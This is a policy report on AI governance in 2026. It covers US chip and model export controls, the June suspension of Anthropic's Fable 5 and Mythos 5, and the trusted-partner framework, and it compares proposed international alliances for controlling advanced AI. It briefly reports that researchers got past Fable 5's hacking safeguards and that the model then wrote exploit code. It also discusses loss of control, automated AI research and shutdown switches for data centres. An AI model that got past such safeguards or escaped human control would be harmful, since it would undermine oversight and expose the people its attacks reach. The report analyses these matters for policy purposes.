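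The Swiss government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, the former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to shape the 2027 Geneva AI summit. It expects the main event to cost about 6 million Swiss francs and will not let sponsors influence the agenda or the political outcome, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council sets out strategic direction for the Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). Before the summit, it plans events and consultations for governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. Countries without a testing institute could use them to make modest, practical requests, such as a say in which dangers the existing institutes test for and a promise that those institutes will warn them promptly when they find one.

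## How control of chips and models gives a coalition power over outsiders

A government that controls something other countries need and cannot easily buy elsewhere can refuse to supply it or attach conditions to the sale. The United States has held this kind of power over advanced chips for longer than over models. It could interrupt Britain's tests of new models because the companies that built them are American.

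### From a scarce part to an export licence

An advanced AI chip depends on several steps that only one or a few companies can perform. Besides Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories, ASML's machines and South Korean memory, chip makers need specialised design software, and Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens sell most of it. A newcomer would need many years to replace any of these suppliers. ASML took about two decades to develop its most advanced machines.

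The scarcity of advanced chips gives power to the companies that make them, and export licensing gives much of that power to their governments. A company that wants to sell a controlled chip abroad must apply to the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which can approve the sale, refuse it or set conditions. In November 2025, for example, the department allowed G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

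American rules also cover many goods that foreign companies make with American software or machinery. TSMC uses both, so when Washington extended the rules in 2020, the company stopped making advanced chips for Huawei, even though the seller was Taiwanese and the buyer Chinese.

In principle, the department could also require buyers to test their AI models for dangerous capabilities before receiving any chips. The conditions it has announced mainly concern theft, resale and military use.

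### Bringing allies into line

In October 2022 the United States stopped its companies from selling China the machines needed to make advanced chips. Chinese factories could still have bought many similar machines from Tokyo Electron in Japan or ASML in the Netherlands, so the rule risked hurting American manufacturers without slowing China much. Washington needed only the cooperation of the Japanese and Dutch governments to contain most of this leakage.

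The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on restricting exports of chipmaking equipment in January 2023 but never published it. Japan began to require export licences for 23 types of equipment that July. The Dutch government, which had kept ASML's most advanced machines out of China since 2019, extended its licensing to some older models in September.

American persuasion was only part of the reason the Netherlands and Japan agreed to restrict exports of their chipmaking machines. Many of these machines contain American technology, so the United States could have claimed authority over their export itself. When it claimed authority over more foreign-made machines in December 2024, it exempted both countries, which had by then adopted similar controls.

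The delay between the American rules and the allied ones gave Chinese factories time to stock up on equipment, and they could still buy older machines afterwards. China's share of ASML's sales rose from about a quarter in 2023 to more than a third in 2024. The Chinese chip maker SMIC has used older machines to produce Huawei's processors.

### How well the chip controls work

The controls have probably done a lot to hold China's share of the world's AI compute to about a tenth. American companies have also spent far more on data centres, so the controls explain only part of the gap with the United States. Smuggling has narrowed that gap.

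Chinese companies can rent chips they are not allowed to import. The law firm Mayer Brown explains in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued three opinions between 2009 and 2014 on software that customers use over the internet. The bureau advised that providing such software was not an export if the customer received no underlying technology or source code. A laboratory in Beijing might therefore train a model on Nvidia chips in Malaysia without importing any. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the bureau regulate such access.

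The controls have had less effect on the quality of the best Chinese models. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat leading American models on at least one independent benchmark, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026). One benchmark is weak evidence that the models are equal. But a shortage of chips seems to limit how many experiments a Chinese company can run and how many customers it can serve more than it limits its ability to build one strong model. This is a serious weakness in the controls for risks that a single developer could cause.

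China can also retaliate by limiting its exports of rare earths. In May 2025 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of chip design software to China, then lifted the restrictions in July as part of a trade deal in which China eased its limits on rare earths. Washington has also changed its policy on chips. It required licences for Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 and agreed to resume sales that summer. In December it decided to allow exports of the more powerful H200, according to the legal affairs site Lawfare.

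Officials who favoured these sales argued that selling the chips would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. This argument about market position is hard to reconcile with the claim that China must not have the chips because of what it might build with them.

Most countries have no rare earths to bargain with and no chip industry, so the controls give Washington more power over them than over China. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule limited how many advanced chips most countries, even Singapore and Israel, could import. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, saying it had "stifled American innovation", according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

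In *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the law firm Jenner & Block listed possible replacements for the rule, including a stricter worldwide licensing system and targeted controls on places where smugglers operate. The administration put much of its effort into selling more American AI technology abroad. Its American AI Exports Program uses diplomats and trade officials to promote complete packages of this technology to foreign buyers, according to the law firm Mintz (2025).

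### Pax Silica

Pax Silica follows the same approach. The Carnegie Endowment calls it a "volte-face" from the Diffusion Rule because it offers partners access that the old rule rationed. Carnegie noted in March 2026 that Pax Silica had no licensing requirements. Its founders included Singapore and Israel, which had faced limits a year earlier.

The partnership had grown to 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026). Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, which would match ITIF's figure if Taiwan takes part without having signed. Bean also reports complaints that the group is unfocused and leaves out Canada and Mexico, two of America's closest trading partners.

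The *Pax Silica Declaration* is a non-binding text of about a page and a half, in which the signatories "recognize", "encourage", "believe" and "intend". They want to reduce their dependence on unreliable suppliers, respond to dumping and overcapacity, and cooperate in enforcing their own policies on sensitive technology. They also say they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology, and they list frontier models among the areas for partnership.

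The declaration imposes no duty on AI safety or human control. It comes closest when it calls trustworthy systems "essential to safeguarding our mutual security and prosperity", but it does not define trustworthy systems or call for testing them. The word "control" appears once, in a passage about keeping technology and infrastructure out of the wrong hands.

A separate AI Opportunity Statement has 35 signatories. ITIF says it covers wider access to AI, faster development and use, and digital infrastructure. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that governments commit in it to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. Neither summary mentions a duty to test models or keep them under human control, and the commitment MLex describes could even discourage a signatory from adopting such a duty.

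That would fit the views of Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who leads the partnership. "We believe in AI opportunity, not AI trepidation," he said in a speech reported by New India Abroad, adding that the United States would resist "burdensome regulations" with effects beyond the borders of the governments that wrote them.

The partnership's power comes from its members' own export laws, above all those of the United States. Neither text itself takes anything away from outsiders. Signing gives a country some hope of favourable treatment under those laws, but the partners learned in June 2026 that it guaranteed little.

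### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of one model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against requests for help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations that wanted to find flaws in their own systems.

Three days later, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government had ordered it to suspend access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality right away, so it switched off both models for everyone.

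Strictly speaking, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model or making it available to any foreign person, according to Mayer Brown. Foreign users would have had to wait for the Commerce Department to grant one.

#### The legal instrument

The department used an "is-informed" letter, which tells a single company, in private, that it needs a licence for something the general rules may not cover. It was the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026). The letter cited two legal grounds:

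- A section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- A section of the export regulations lets it require a licence when goods might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

The second ground fits the order badly. Harvard Law Review's essay points out that the regulation concerns a short list of countries, while the letter covered foreigners of every nationality. The letter treated a bank in Tokyo the same way as a Russian intelligence agency.

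Lawyers also questioned whether using a model counts as an export. A customer in Paris can get an answer from Fable 5, but the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, stay on the company's servers. The essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this exchange as a release of the technology. The government's best reply would probably concern distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers to a huge number of questions. But the regulations have not usually treated the mere possibility of copying as a release.

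The decision was quick and involved few people. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the bureau, told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to (S&P Global, 2026).

#### What prompted it and how it ended

Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to identify software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, several weaker ones found the same flaws, and every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.7.

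The company had an obvious interest in that result. If the result is right, though, the order kept foreigners from using Fable 5 for something they could already do with a Chinese model.

| Date in 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Released to the public | Released to selected partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
| 26 June | Still off | Allowed for organisations on a government list |
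| 30 June | Controls lifted | Controls lifted |
| 1 July | Back worldwide | Back for a set of US organisations, with foreign partners still waiting |

Before the controls ended, Anthropic trained a new filter that it said blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also agreed to look for and report security risks, work with the government on how it releases current and future models, and disclose malicious use, according to Cybersecurity News (2026). The Commerce Department kept the right to restore the licence requirement if the company broke these promises or circumstances changed.

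### Allies were cut off too

The order made no exception for members of the G7 or Pax Silica. When the G7 leaders met in Évian a few days later, President Emmanuel Macron of France said it was good that Washington recognised the dangers of frontier models but called its response "strictly nationalist", according to Newsday (2026).

Before the order, organisations in more than 15 countries, including some in health care, power and water, had been using Mythos to look for weaknesses in their systems, according to Arab News' *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access to cutting-edge US AI models* (2026).

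Pax Silica's partners met in Washington on 25 June, when both models were still off. The EU and several European governments signed the declaration that week, endorsing the promise of access while they lacked it. The EU did have access to a specialised American model, OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) quotes Omran Sharaf, an Emirati assistant foreign minister, who wanted partners to help set the standards "rather than having something that gets imposed".

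### Who counts as a trusted partner

At Évian, G7 officials talked with Lutnick about using the "trusted partners" scheme to get around the restrictions. A diplomat told Reuters that the partners could be countries or companies. Allied governments wanted to use the models to strengthen their cyber defences.

The phrase already had a place in American policy. President Trump had used it in Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, ten days before the letter to Anthropic. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) in the Federal Register, sets up a voluntary process:

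1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, decides whether a model's hacking abilities make it a "covered frontier model". The tests behind this decision are classified.
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners that get the model early.

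Nobody has published criteria for becoming a partner. The order gives its purposes as secure innovation and the protection of critical infrastructure, and elsewhere names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as possible users. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that nobody can properly assess an organisation's eligibility without criteria. It proposes that the government's standards institute publish criteria based on what an organisation does, and that independent research centres check the NSA's tests.

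Foreign governments know even less about their chances, because the White House has kept secret its framework for vetting models. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a partner. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* (2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished and that it remained unclear whether the rules prevented developers from sharing models with other governments.

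#### Who decides

Formally, developers and officials choose partners together. In July, however, The Next Web reported that, according to CNBC's sources, Anthropic and OpenAI would need explicit government approval for their lists of partners. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that companies take part voluntarily.

Writers at think tanks on both the left and the right doubt that the framework is voluntary. The progressive Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) calls it voluntary "in name only". *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, argues that the order created an involuntary approval system in practice. The order states that it authorises no mandatory licensing, but developers know that if they refuse to cooperate, the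 Commerce Department can send them a letter like the one Anthropic received. In June, OpenAI agreed to give GPT-5.6 first to a small group whose names it had shared with the government.

#### What can be appealed

An organisation that fails to become a trusted partner has almost no remedy. The executive order sets up no appeal and states that it creates no right enforceable in court against the government.

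Export controls offer slightly more room for challenge. A company can appeal many of the bureau's decisions, but only to the official who runs the bureau, and the 2018 act exempts such decisions from the usual law on court review of government agencies. People can still argue in court that the department has exceeded its powers. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, made that argument in a lawsuit on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never rule on it.

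A foreign government has to rely on diplomacy. Britain lobbied successfully over model testing, which suggests that diplomacy can work for a close ally, but Britain's example gives other countries no procedure to follow.

### Control of dangerous AI or national advantage

There are good reasons to see the June order as an attempt to control dangerous AI. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 is the same model with safeguards, and the government had learned of a way to bypass them. The government acted within three days of the launch and restored access only after the company fixed the fault.

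The order also hurt a leading American company and its American customers, a harm that a government interested only in commercial advantage would have avoided. After Kimi K3 came out, David Sacks, who used to run AI policy at the White House, said the United States would lose the AI race if it got bogged down in its own rules.

A similar argument applies to chips, since a longer American lead would leave more time for caution. This depends on the United States using the extra time to be cautious, but the administration's stated aim in the executive order is to enhance "our global AI dominance".

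Those who see a bid for advantage can point to the wording of the June letter, which restricted people by nationality. Under its terms, an American criminal could legally keep using Fable 5 but a hospital in Osaka could not. When the government first relaxed the order, it restored access to American organisations before allied ones, although foreign hospitals and power companies had also been using Mythos for defence.

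The later framework has a similar bias. According to Axios, it leaves out open models, which nobody can recall once the public has downloaded them. It also encourages companies to submit models that are close to release instead of earlier versions. A review at that stage might catch a model that helps hackers, but it would come too late for one that got out of control during training or internal use.

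The June order looks like a sincere but badly targeted attempt to prevent misuse. The chip controls have mostly served military and economic competition with China. Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* (2026) says Pax Silica is meant to build a coalition "to compete with China" on AI supply chains. There is no public sign that the United States has used any of these tools to make a developer show that it can keep a model under human control.

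Within hours, the June letter changed what people in every country could use, far faster than any summit or treaty has. A similar letter from Washington might require a company to withhold a model from foreign users until the model passed a test for loss of control. Other governments can ask for such a letter, but they cannot force Washington to send one.

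## Proposed alliances to control advanced AI, with and without China

The United States has enough power over chips and models to make AI developers show that they can control their systems. Since 2024, several writers have proposed alliances that would use that power to do so. They disagree most about China. Some would start with democracies and keep advanced chips from China until it accepts their rules. Others think an agreement can work only if China helps to lead it.

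### Four designs

In June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in *Policy on the AI Exponential* for a coalition of democracies that would share chips, deny them to adversaries and coordinate their safety rules. He expects other countries to join as the benefits of membership and the disadvantages of staying out grow. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it would gain if they were denied chips, whatever the merits of the plan.

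*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) had proposed a similar alliance two years earlier, with more attention to poorer countries. Members would regulate their own frontier developers, share the benefits of AI and stop dangerous systems from spreading to nonmembers. The title refers to President Eisenhower's 1953 "Atoms for Peace" speech, which laid the foundation for international rules on nuclear technology.

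In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes that governments jointly develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. He modelled the project on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites. He calls the plan work in progress and expects many of the details to be wrong.

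*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a worldwide halt, possibly for decades, under a treaty led by the United States and China, which the paper drafts article by article. Scher, Abecassis and their colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that considers superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task) likely to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods.

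| | Amodei | O'Keefe | MacAskill | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founders | Democracies | The US and its democratic allies | The US and eight allies | The US and China |
| Place for China | Outside until it meets the members' standards | Left open | Invited to join, but not as a founder | Founder with a veto |
| Main restriction | No release of models that fail safety tests | Common safety standards for frontier models | No very large training runs outside the project without permission | No large training runs, and limits on research |
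| Checks | Tests within each country | Inspections, peer review and intelligence | Oversight of training, shared off switches | Chip registers, resident inspectors and intelligence |
| Treatment of outsiders | Adversaries get no chips | No chips, and perhaps no cloud computing | No AI trade for countries that break the training limit | No chips, then sanctions, and force as a last resort |
| What outsiders receive | Nothing specific | Little, since benefits go mainly to members | Profits and access to models if they respect the limit | Little, though they could still rent monitored chips |
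| Votes | No rule given | No rule given | By stake, with 52% for the US | The US and China must agree |

### What developers could no longer do

Amodei compares frontier models to aircraft and proposes that an independent tester examine each model above a certain size for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse the model's release. O'Keefe also starts with tests for dangerous capabilities, and would let each country set its own policy for models that lack such capabilities.

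MacAskill's plan and the one by Scher and colleagues both limit training instead, measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs while training a model. MacAskill would require permission for any training run above 10^27 FLOP outside the joint project. Scher and colleagues would ban all runs above 10^24, a thousand times lower, and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Its developer could train it again without permission under MacAskill's plan, but not under Scher's.

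The gap is so wide because the two plans have opposite aims. MacAskill's project would train models perhaps three to ten times larger than companies otherwise would, and would eventually build superintelligence. He would restrict everyone else so that the project has a long enough lead to slow down when it needs to. Scher's team thinks nobody, however careful, knows how to make such a system safe.

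A limit on training becomes less effective as methods improve. Scher's team cites an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that once needed 10^24 FLOP would need about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, barely enough to require approval. The treaty would therefore also ban research that makes general AI more capable, which its drafters call "normally a bad idea" but necessary. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, few enough for governments to interview many of them and track where they work.

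#### Pacing automated research

AI systems now do some of this research themselves, as the British testing institute warned the prime minister in 2026. At least one leading developer has asked governments for measures to deal with this. Amodei wants mandatory tests of how far a model can automate research, backed by the power to block it, and says stronger measures may soon be necessary.

Blocking a model's release is a poor way to control automated research, because a company can use the model for research inside its own laboratory for months without selling it. The next model may be finished before a regulator has ruled on the last. To set the pace of automated research, a government would need to know how much computing power a company gives to AI systems doing research and be able to limit it.

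The other plans come closer to this. Under MacAskill's draft treaty, a developer that wants to exceed the training limit must accept oversight to verify that it is not making its model able to meaningfully automate AI research. The joint project could use its lead to pause, and MacAskill thinks a pause of even a few months could be hugely valuable. But he also proposes that governments fund larger training runs, which he accepts would bring AGI sooner.

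Scher and colleagues wanted a halt before AI could do much of the work of AI research. Once a model can do that work, inspectors have to monitor what it does as well as what companies train. Scher and colleagues expect this to be much harder than monitoring training alone. In August 2025 they judged that existing models did not obviously speed up research enough to matter, so their treaty lets companies keep running them. That judgement now looks out of date, and a government adopting the draft today would probably need to add limits on how companies use existing models.

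### Who would decide

Amodei wants each member to keep full authority over its own affairs and gives no rule for settling disagreements. O'Keefe expects members to negotiate common standards, with procedures to restrain the more powerful members, but does not say what those procedures would be. Without such rules, the country with the most chips would usually get its way.

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, explains Intelsat's detailed rules, which worked for years. In 1964 the United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements to own a satellite system together. Votes depended on expected use, which the members estimated from telephone traffic. The United States began with 60.1 per cent of the votes, and a cap on later members' votes ensured it would keep at least 50.5 per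 cent.

It still needed allies for fourteen kinds of important decision, which required another 12.5 percentage points of the vote. Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5 between them, so at least one European country had to agree. For some of these decisions, such as budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 points if the members had not agreed within 60 days, so the Europeans could delay a launch but not block it forever. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously.

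The interim agreements also committed the United States to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect in 1973 and capped the American vote at 40 per cent. Intelsat had reached every continent by 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The United States had the technology and the money to build the system alone, but it chose partners largely because it wanted to win over developing countries during the Cold War and because foreign governments controlled the land needed for ground stations.

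#### Votes in the AGI project

The nine founders of MacAskill's project would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are important to chip making. The United States would hold 52 per cent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 per cent between them. Countries that respected the training limit would receive 10 per cent, half of it divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 per cent would be for sale to other countries and to companies.

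Each member's voting power would depend on its equity. The United States could decide ordinary questions alone, and no group of other members could ever outvote it. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model or what values to train into it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders. For these decisions, the United States would have to persuade five of the other eight founders.

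The founders' consent is a more important safeguard than the two-thirds rule, because companies could buy equity but could not vote. If companies bought the whole 23 per cent, the United States would hold 52 of the 77 voting points, or 67.5 per cent, enough to pass the two-thirds test by itself. Yet the draft treaty attached to the plan requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions and leaves out the founders' consent. If members counted votes this way, the treaty could let the United States make major decisions alone, although it was supposed to share them.

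Intelsat's history is also a weaker guide to the later stages of an AGI project. The United States accepted a smaller vote in 1973, when it still needed other countries as customers and hosts. MacAskill would postpone the permanent agreement until as late as five years after AGI arrives or 2045, whichever comes first. If AGI is as powerful as he expects, the country that controls most of it may no longer need anything from its partners by then.

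#### A council of two

Scher and colleagues drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would form an executive council. A technical body would do the daily work, but either country could veto its decisions. If both countries agreed, the council could amend the treaty for every member. Other countries could recommend changes, attend a review conference every three years and perhaps join the council later. The drafters defend this arrangement partly because rules are quicker and easier to update when the technology changes if few countries have to approve them.

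### How they would check

Scher's team gives the most detailed account of inspection. Within 120 days of the treaty taking effect, governments would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, and move it to a declared site. Inspectors would work there permanently. They could measure power use and network traffic, and have the operator rerun a declared job to check that it matched the operator's description.

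The drafters chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size would need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the banned level of 10^24. A hobbyist would therefore be very unlikely to break the ban by accident, and anyone trying to cheat would need much more equipment. The drafters think intelligence agencies could probably locate a data centre with around 10,000 H100s, but they are unsure about one with 1,000 and expect clusters below 100 to be quite hard to find. At the same speed per chip, 1,000 hidden H100s would reach the banned level in about 12 days.

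Smugglers have already brought many advanced chips into China, so hidden clusters are a realistic worry. The Chinese government could probably find most of those chips if it wanted to, but foreign inspectors would have far more trouble without its help.

The draft treaty lets members ask for an inspection of a suspicious site, which the host country must open within 24 hours. But the executive council has to approve each inspection by consensus, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself. Each could still watch the other with its own spies and satellites, the treaty offers whistleblowers protection and asylum, and a veto would look like an admission of guilt. The veto is still a serious gap, because these are the two countries most able to build a superintelligence in secret.

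O'Keefe proposes combining inspections by a central organisation, reviews by other members, and intelligence gathering by the most powerful states. He admits that nobody yet knows whether such checks can work at an acceptable cost. He also expects a government to regulate private companies more willingly than its own military projects, which may become a larger part of frontier AI.

The founders of MacAskill's project would mainly need protection from the United States, which would host half of the data centres. MacAskill proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches that could shut down the data centres. If the technology allows it, the project would also encrypt its models and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. The switches would be useful only if the host country couldn't disconnect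 them, and engineers have yet to show that they can build switches that a determined host government couldn't disable.

Amodei leaves testing to an agency in each country or to private firms that it licenses. Regulators would learn from one another, but he does not propose that members inspect each other's laboratories. Japan would therefore have to trust American tests of American models, much as Britain had to during the dispute over early access in September 2026.

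### What outsiders would face

All four plans use the supply of chips as a reward and a penalty. O'Keefe proposes the most generous reward. Rich members would owe poorer ones help such as cheap access to frontier models, computing capacity, training or cash, and the recipients would help design the whole package from the beginning. He recognises that a country could accept chips and models, then leave the alliance and keep them, so the most useful kinds of help are also the riskiest to give.

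Under MacAskill's proposal, countries that never join would also receive part of the project's profits, access to some of its models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, provided they stayed below the training limit and did not attack members. The 5 per cent of equity that is divided equally would give each of about 190 countries less than 0.03 per cent, so a country as populous as Nigeria would get far more from the half divided by population. MacAskill admits that the choice of founders is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population", but thinks it may be the only feasible way to stop one country from making every decision alone.

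Scher and colleagues' draft treaty goes furthest in the other direction. Countries outside the treaty could not own large clusters of AI chips, and members would normally refuse to sell them any. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The draft calls this a last resort and forbids annexation. An attacking country would have to explain publicly what it was targeting and what would make it stop.

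These powers would apply to countries that had never signed. The executive council would review each attack afterwards, but since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a ruling against itself. The drafters argue that states already attack facilities they consider dangerous, as Israel and the United States did in Iran in June 2025, and that written conditions would make such attacks more predictable. That is a fair point about attacks that would happen anyway, but the treaty might also encourage new ones, since members would promise not to retaliate.

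### The dispute over China

Part of the case for starting without China is that allies could agree on common tests soon, while a treaty with China might take years. Allies already share secrets, trade in chip-making equipment and restrict some of the same exports. O'Keefe notes that the United States and its democratic allies contribute more than 90 per cent of the value of the semiconductor supply chain, so they would also have considerable leverage in later negotiations.

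Amodei adds a moral and military argument. He compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War, and fears that advanced AI could make dictatorships permanent. Anyone who shares these views will see danger in giving the Chinese government an equal place in the alliance. A coalition with a long lead might also slow AI development at a critical moment without being overtaken.

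But the same comparison gives China a strong reason to race. Chinese leaders who accept the comparison are unlikely to slow down while a rival coalition denies them chips, pools its military AI and hopes, in Amodei's words, to "contain and outcompete" regimes committed to repression. They would probably spend more on their own chip industry. O'Keefe warned that success in this effort would seriously weaken his proposed alliance unless it admitted China.

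The lead may also be too short to help much. In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that if the United States stopped on its own, a Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. These rough estimates suggest that adding China would gain far more time than a better-organised alliance among countries that already cooperate.

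An agreement with China would cover most of the world's AI compute and nearly all frontier laboratories, and Barrett's work suggests that two parties can enforce a treaty more easily than a larger group can. The main obstacle is trust, because each government would expect the other to hide chips, and inspections could expose military and commercial secrets. The United States would also have to give up its lead, which the drafters list among the drawbacks.

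Both governments might also misuse the treaty at home, for example by using registers of chips and researchers to watch political opponents. The two countries would be deciding for everyone else, and verification cannot settle whether they have the authority to do so. Scher's team replies that without a treaty, a handful of people at a private company might come to control superintelligence. That may be true, but the danger of giving a few people so much power is a reason to limit the inspectors as well as the companies.

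The plans that would let China join do not make joining very attractive. Amodei would require members to reject AI-powered repression, which the Communist Party would be very unlikely to accept. MacAskill keeps Taiwan out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join, but China would be paying for a project that its main rival controlled. Even if it bought all 23 per cent of the equity on sale, it could not block a major decision that all the founders supported.

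Which side has the better argument depends on the danger. If criminals are using American models to attack hospitals, safety rules among democracies would do a great deal of good even without China. If any capable developer could lose control of a system and cause a catastrophe, rules that leave out China, the second-largest AI power, cannot be enough. Governments could pursue common tests among allies and limits with China at the same time. Denying China chips makes this difficult, because it is central to Amodei's coalition and one of the things China would most want to negotiate away.

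### Ryan's objection and the replies to it

In *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, published by the Toda Peace Institute, Ryan (2026) welcomed Amodei's call for binding rules but rejected his plan for extending them to other countries. He argued that a pathogen designed with AI would not stop at the coalition's borders, so governments need to see what is happening in countries they do not trust. A coalition of friendly states can mostly see only what its own members are doing, whereas the inspection system for nuclear energy covers rivals as well as allies.

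Ryan also objected that developing countries appear in Amodei's plan only as recipients of benefits, although many have weak cyber defences and hospitals that could not cope with a sudden epidemic. Countries that had no part in writing the rules would be less willing to help enforce them. He recommended a UN General Assembly process on checking frontier AI, a central role for the most exposed countries in setting test standards, and a body with authority beyond any one coalition to restrict the most dangerous systems.

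Amodei's essay replies in part by presenting the democracies as a starting point, and he hopes that the whole world will eventually join. Rules for American companies would also protect people in Kenya and Peru from American models, even if those countries never joined, which answers the charge that the coalition would be useless to outsiders. But the coalition would still struggle to see what is happening inside China, and countries that joined later would still find the standards already written.

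Defenders of the coalition can also point out that a UN process needs the consent of the same powerful governments as a small coalition does, and can lose it after years of work. Ryan recalls that governments spent about a decade on an inspection system for the treaty banning biological weapons before the United States rejected the draft in 2001, though he takes this as a reason to start early on AI. MacAskill considers a UN-led project more legitimate than his own proposal, but less feasible and more likely to deadlock in the Security Council.

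Ryan's case for verification is stronger than his case for his choice of forum. His argument for inspecting rivals doesn't require 193 countries to design the inspections, and the United States and China could begin on their own. His point about exposed countries would then be even stronger, because those countries would have no seat.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The U.S. and Chinese governments have begun to talk, but what they have agreed to is much more modest than any of these plans. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes their statements of September 2026, in which they agreed only to "exchange views on risks and benefits", in what the White House calls the Super Intelligence Dialogue, and to set up the incident channel. Neither statement limits what a company in either country may build.

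According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but analysts saw value in working groups that could keep disputes from escalating. The two sides also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries.

On 10 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said at a dinner in New York that the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before companies deploy them and how to keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). If American and Chinese officials agreed on even one test for loss of control, both governments could ask their companies to run it and compare the results.

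Bessent also wanted each government to be able to alert the other quickly if a model from its own country was involved in a serious incident. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that nobody had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. Such a procedure could be more specific. Under the treaty by Scher's team, a country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself.

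#### The statement on military decisions

The clearest result of the November meetings concerned the military use of AI. After President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen, Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" (Faisal, 2026, *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI*).

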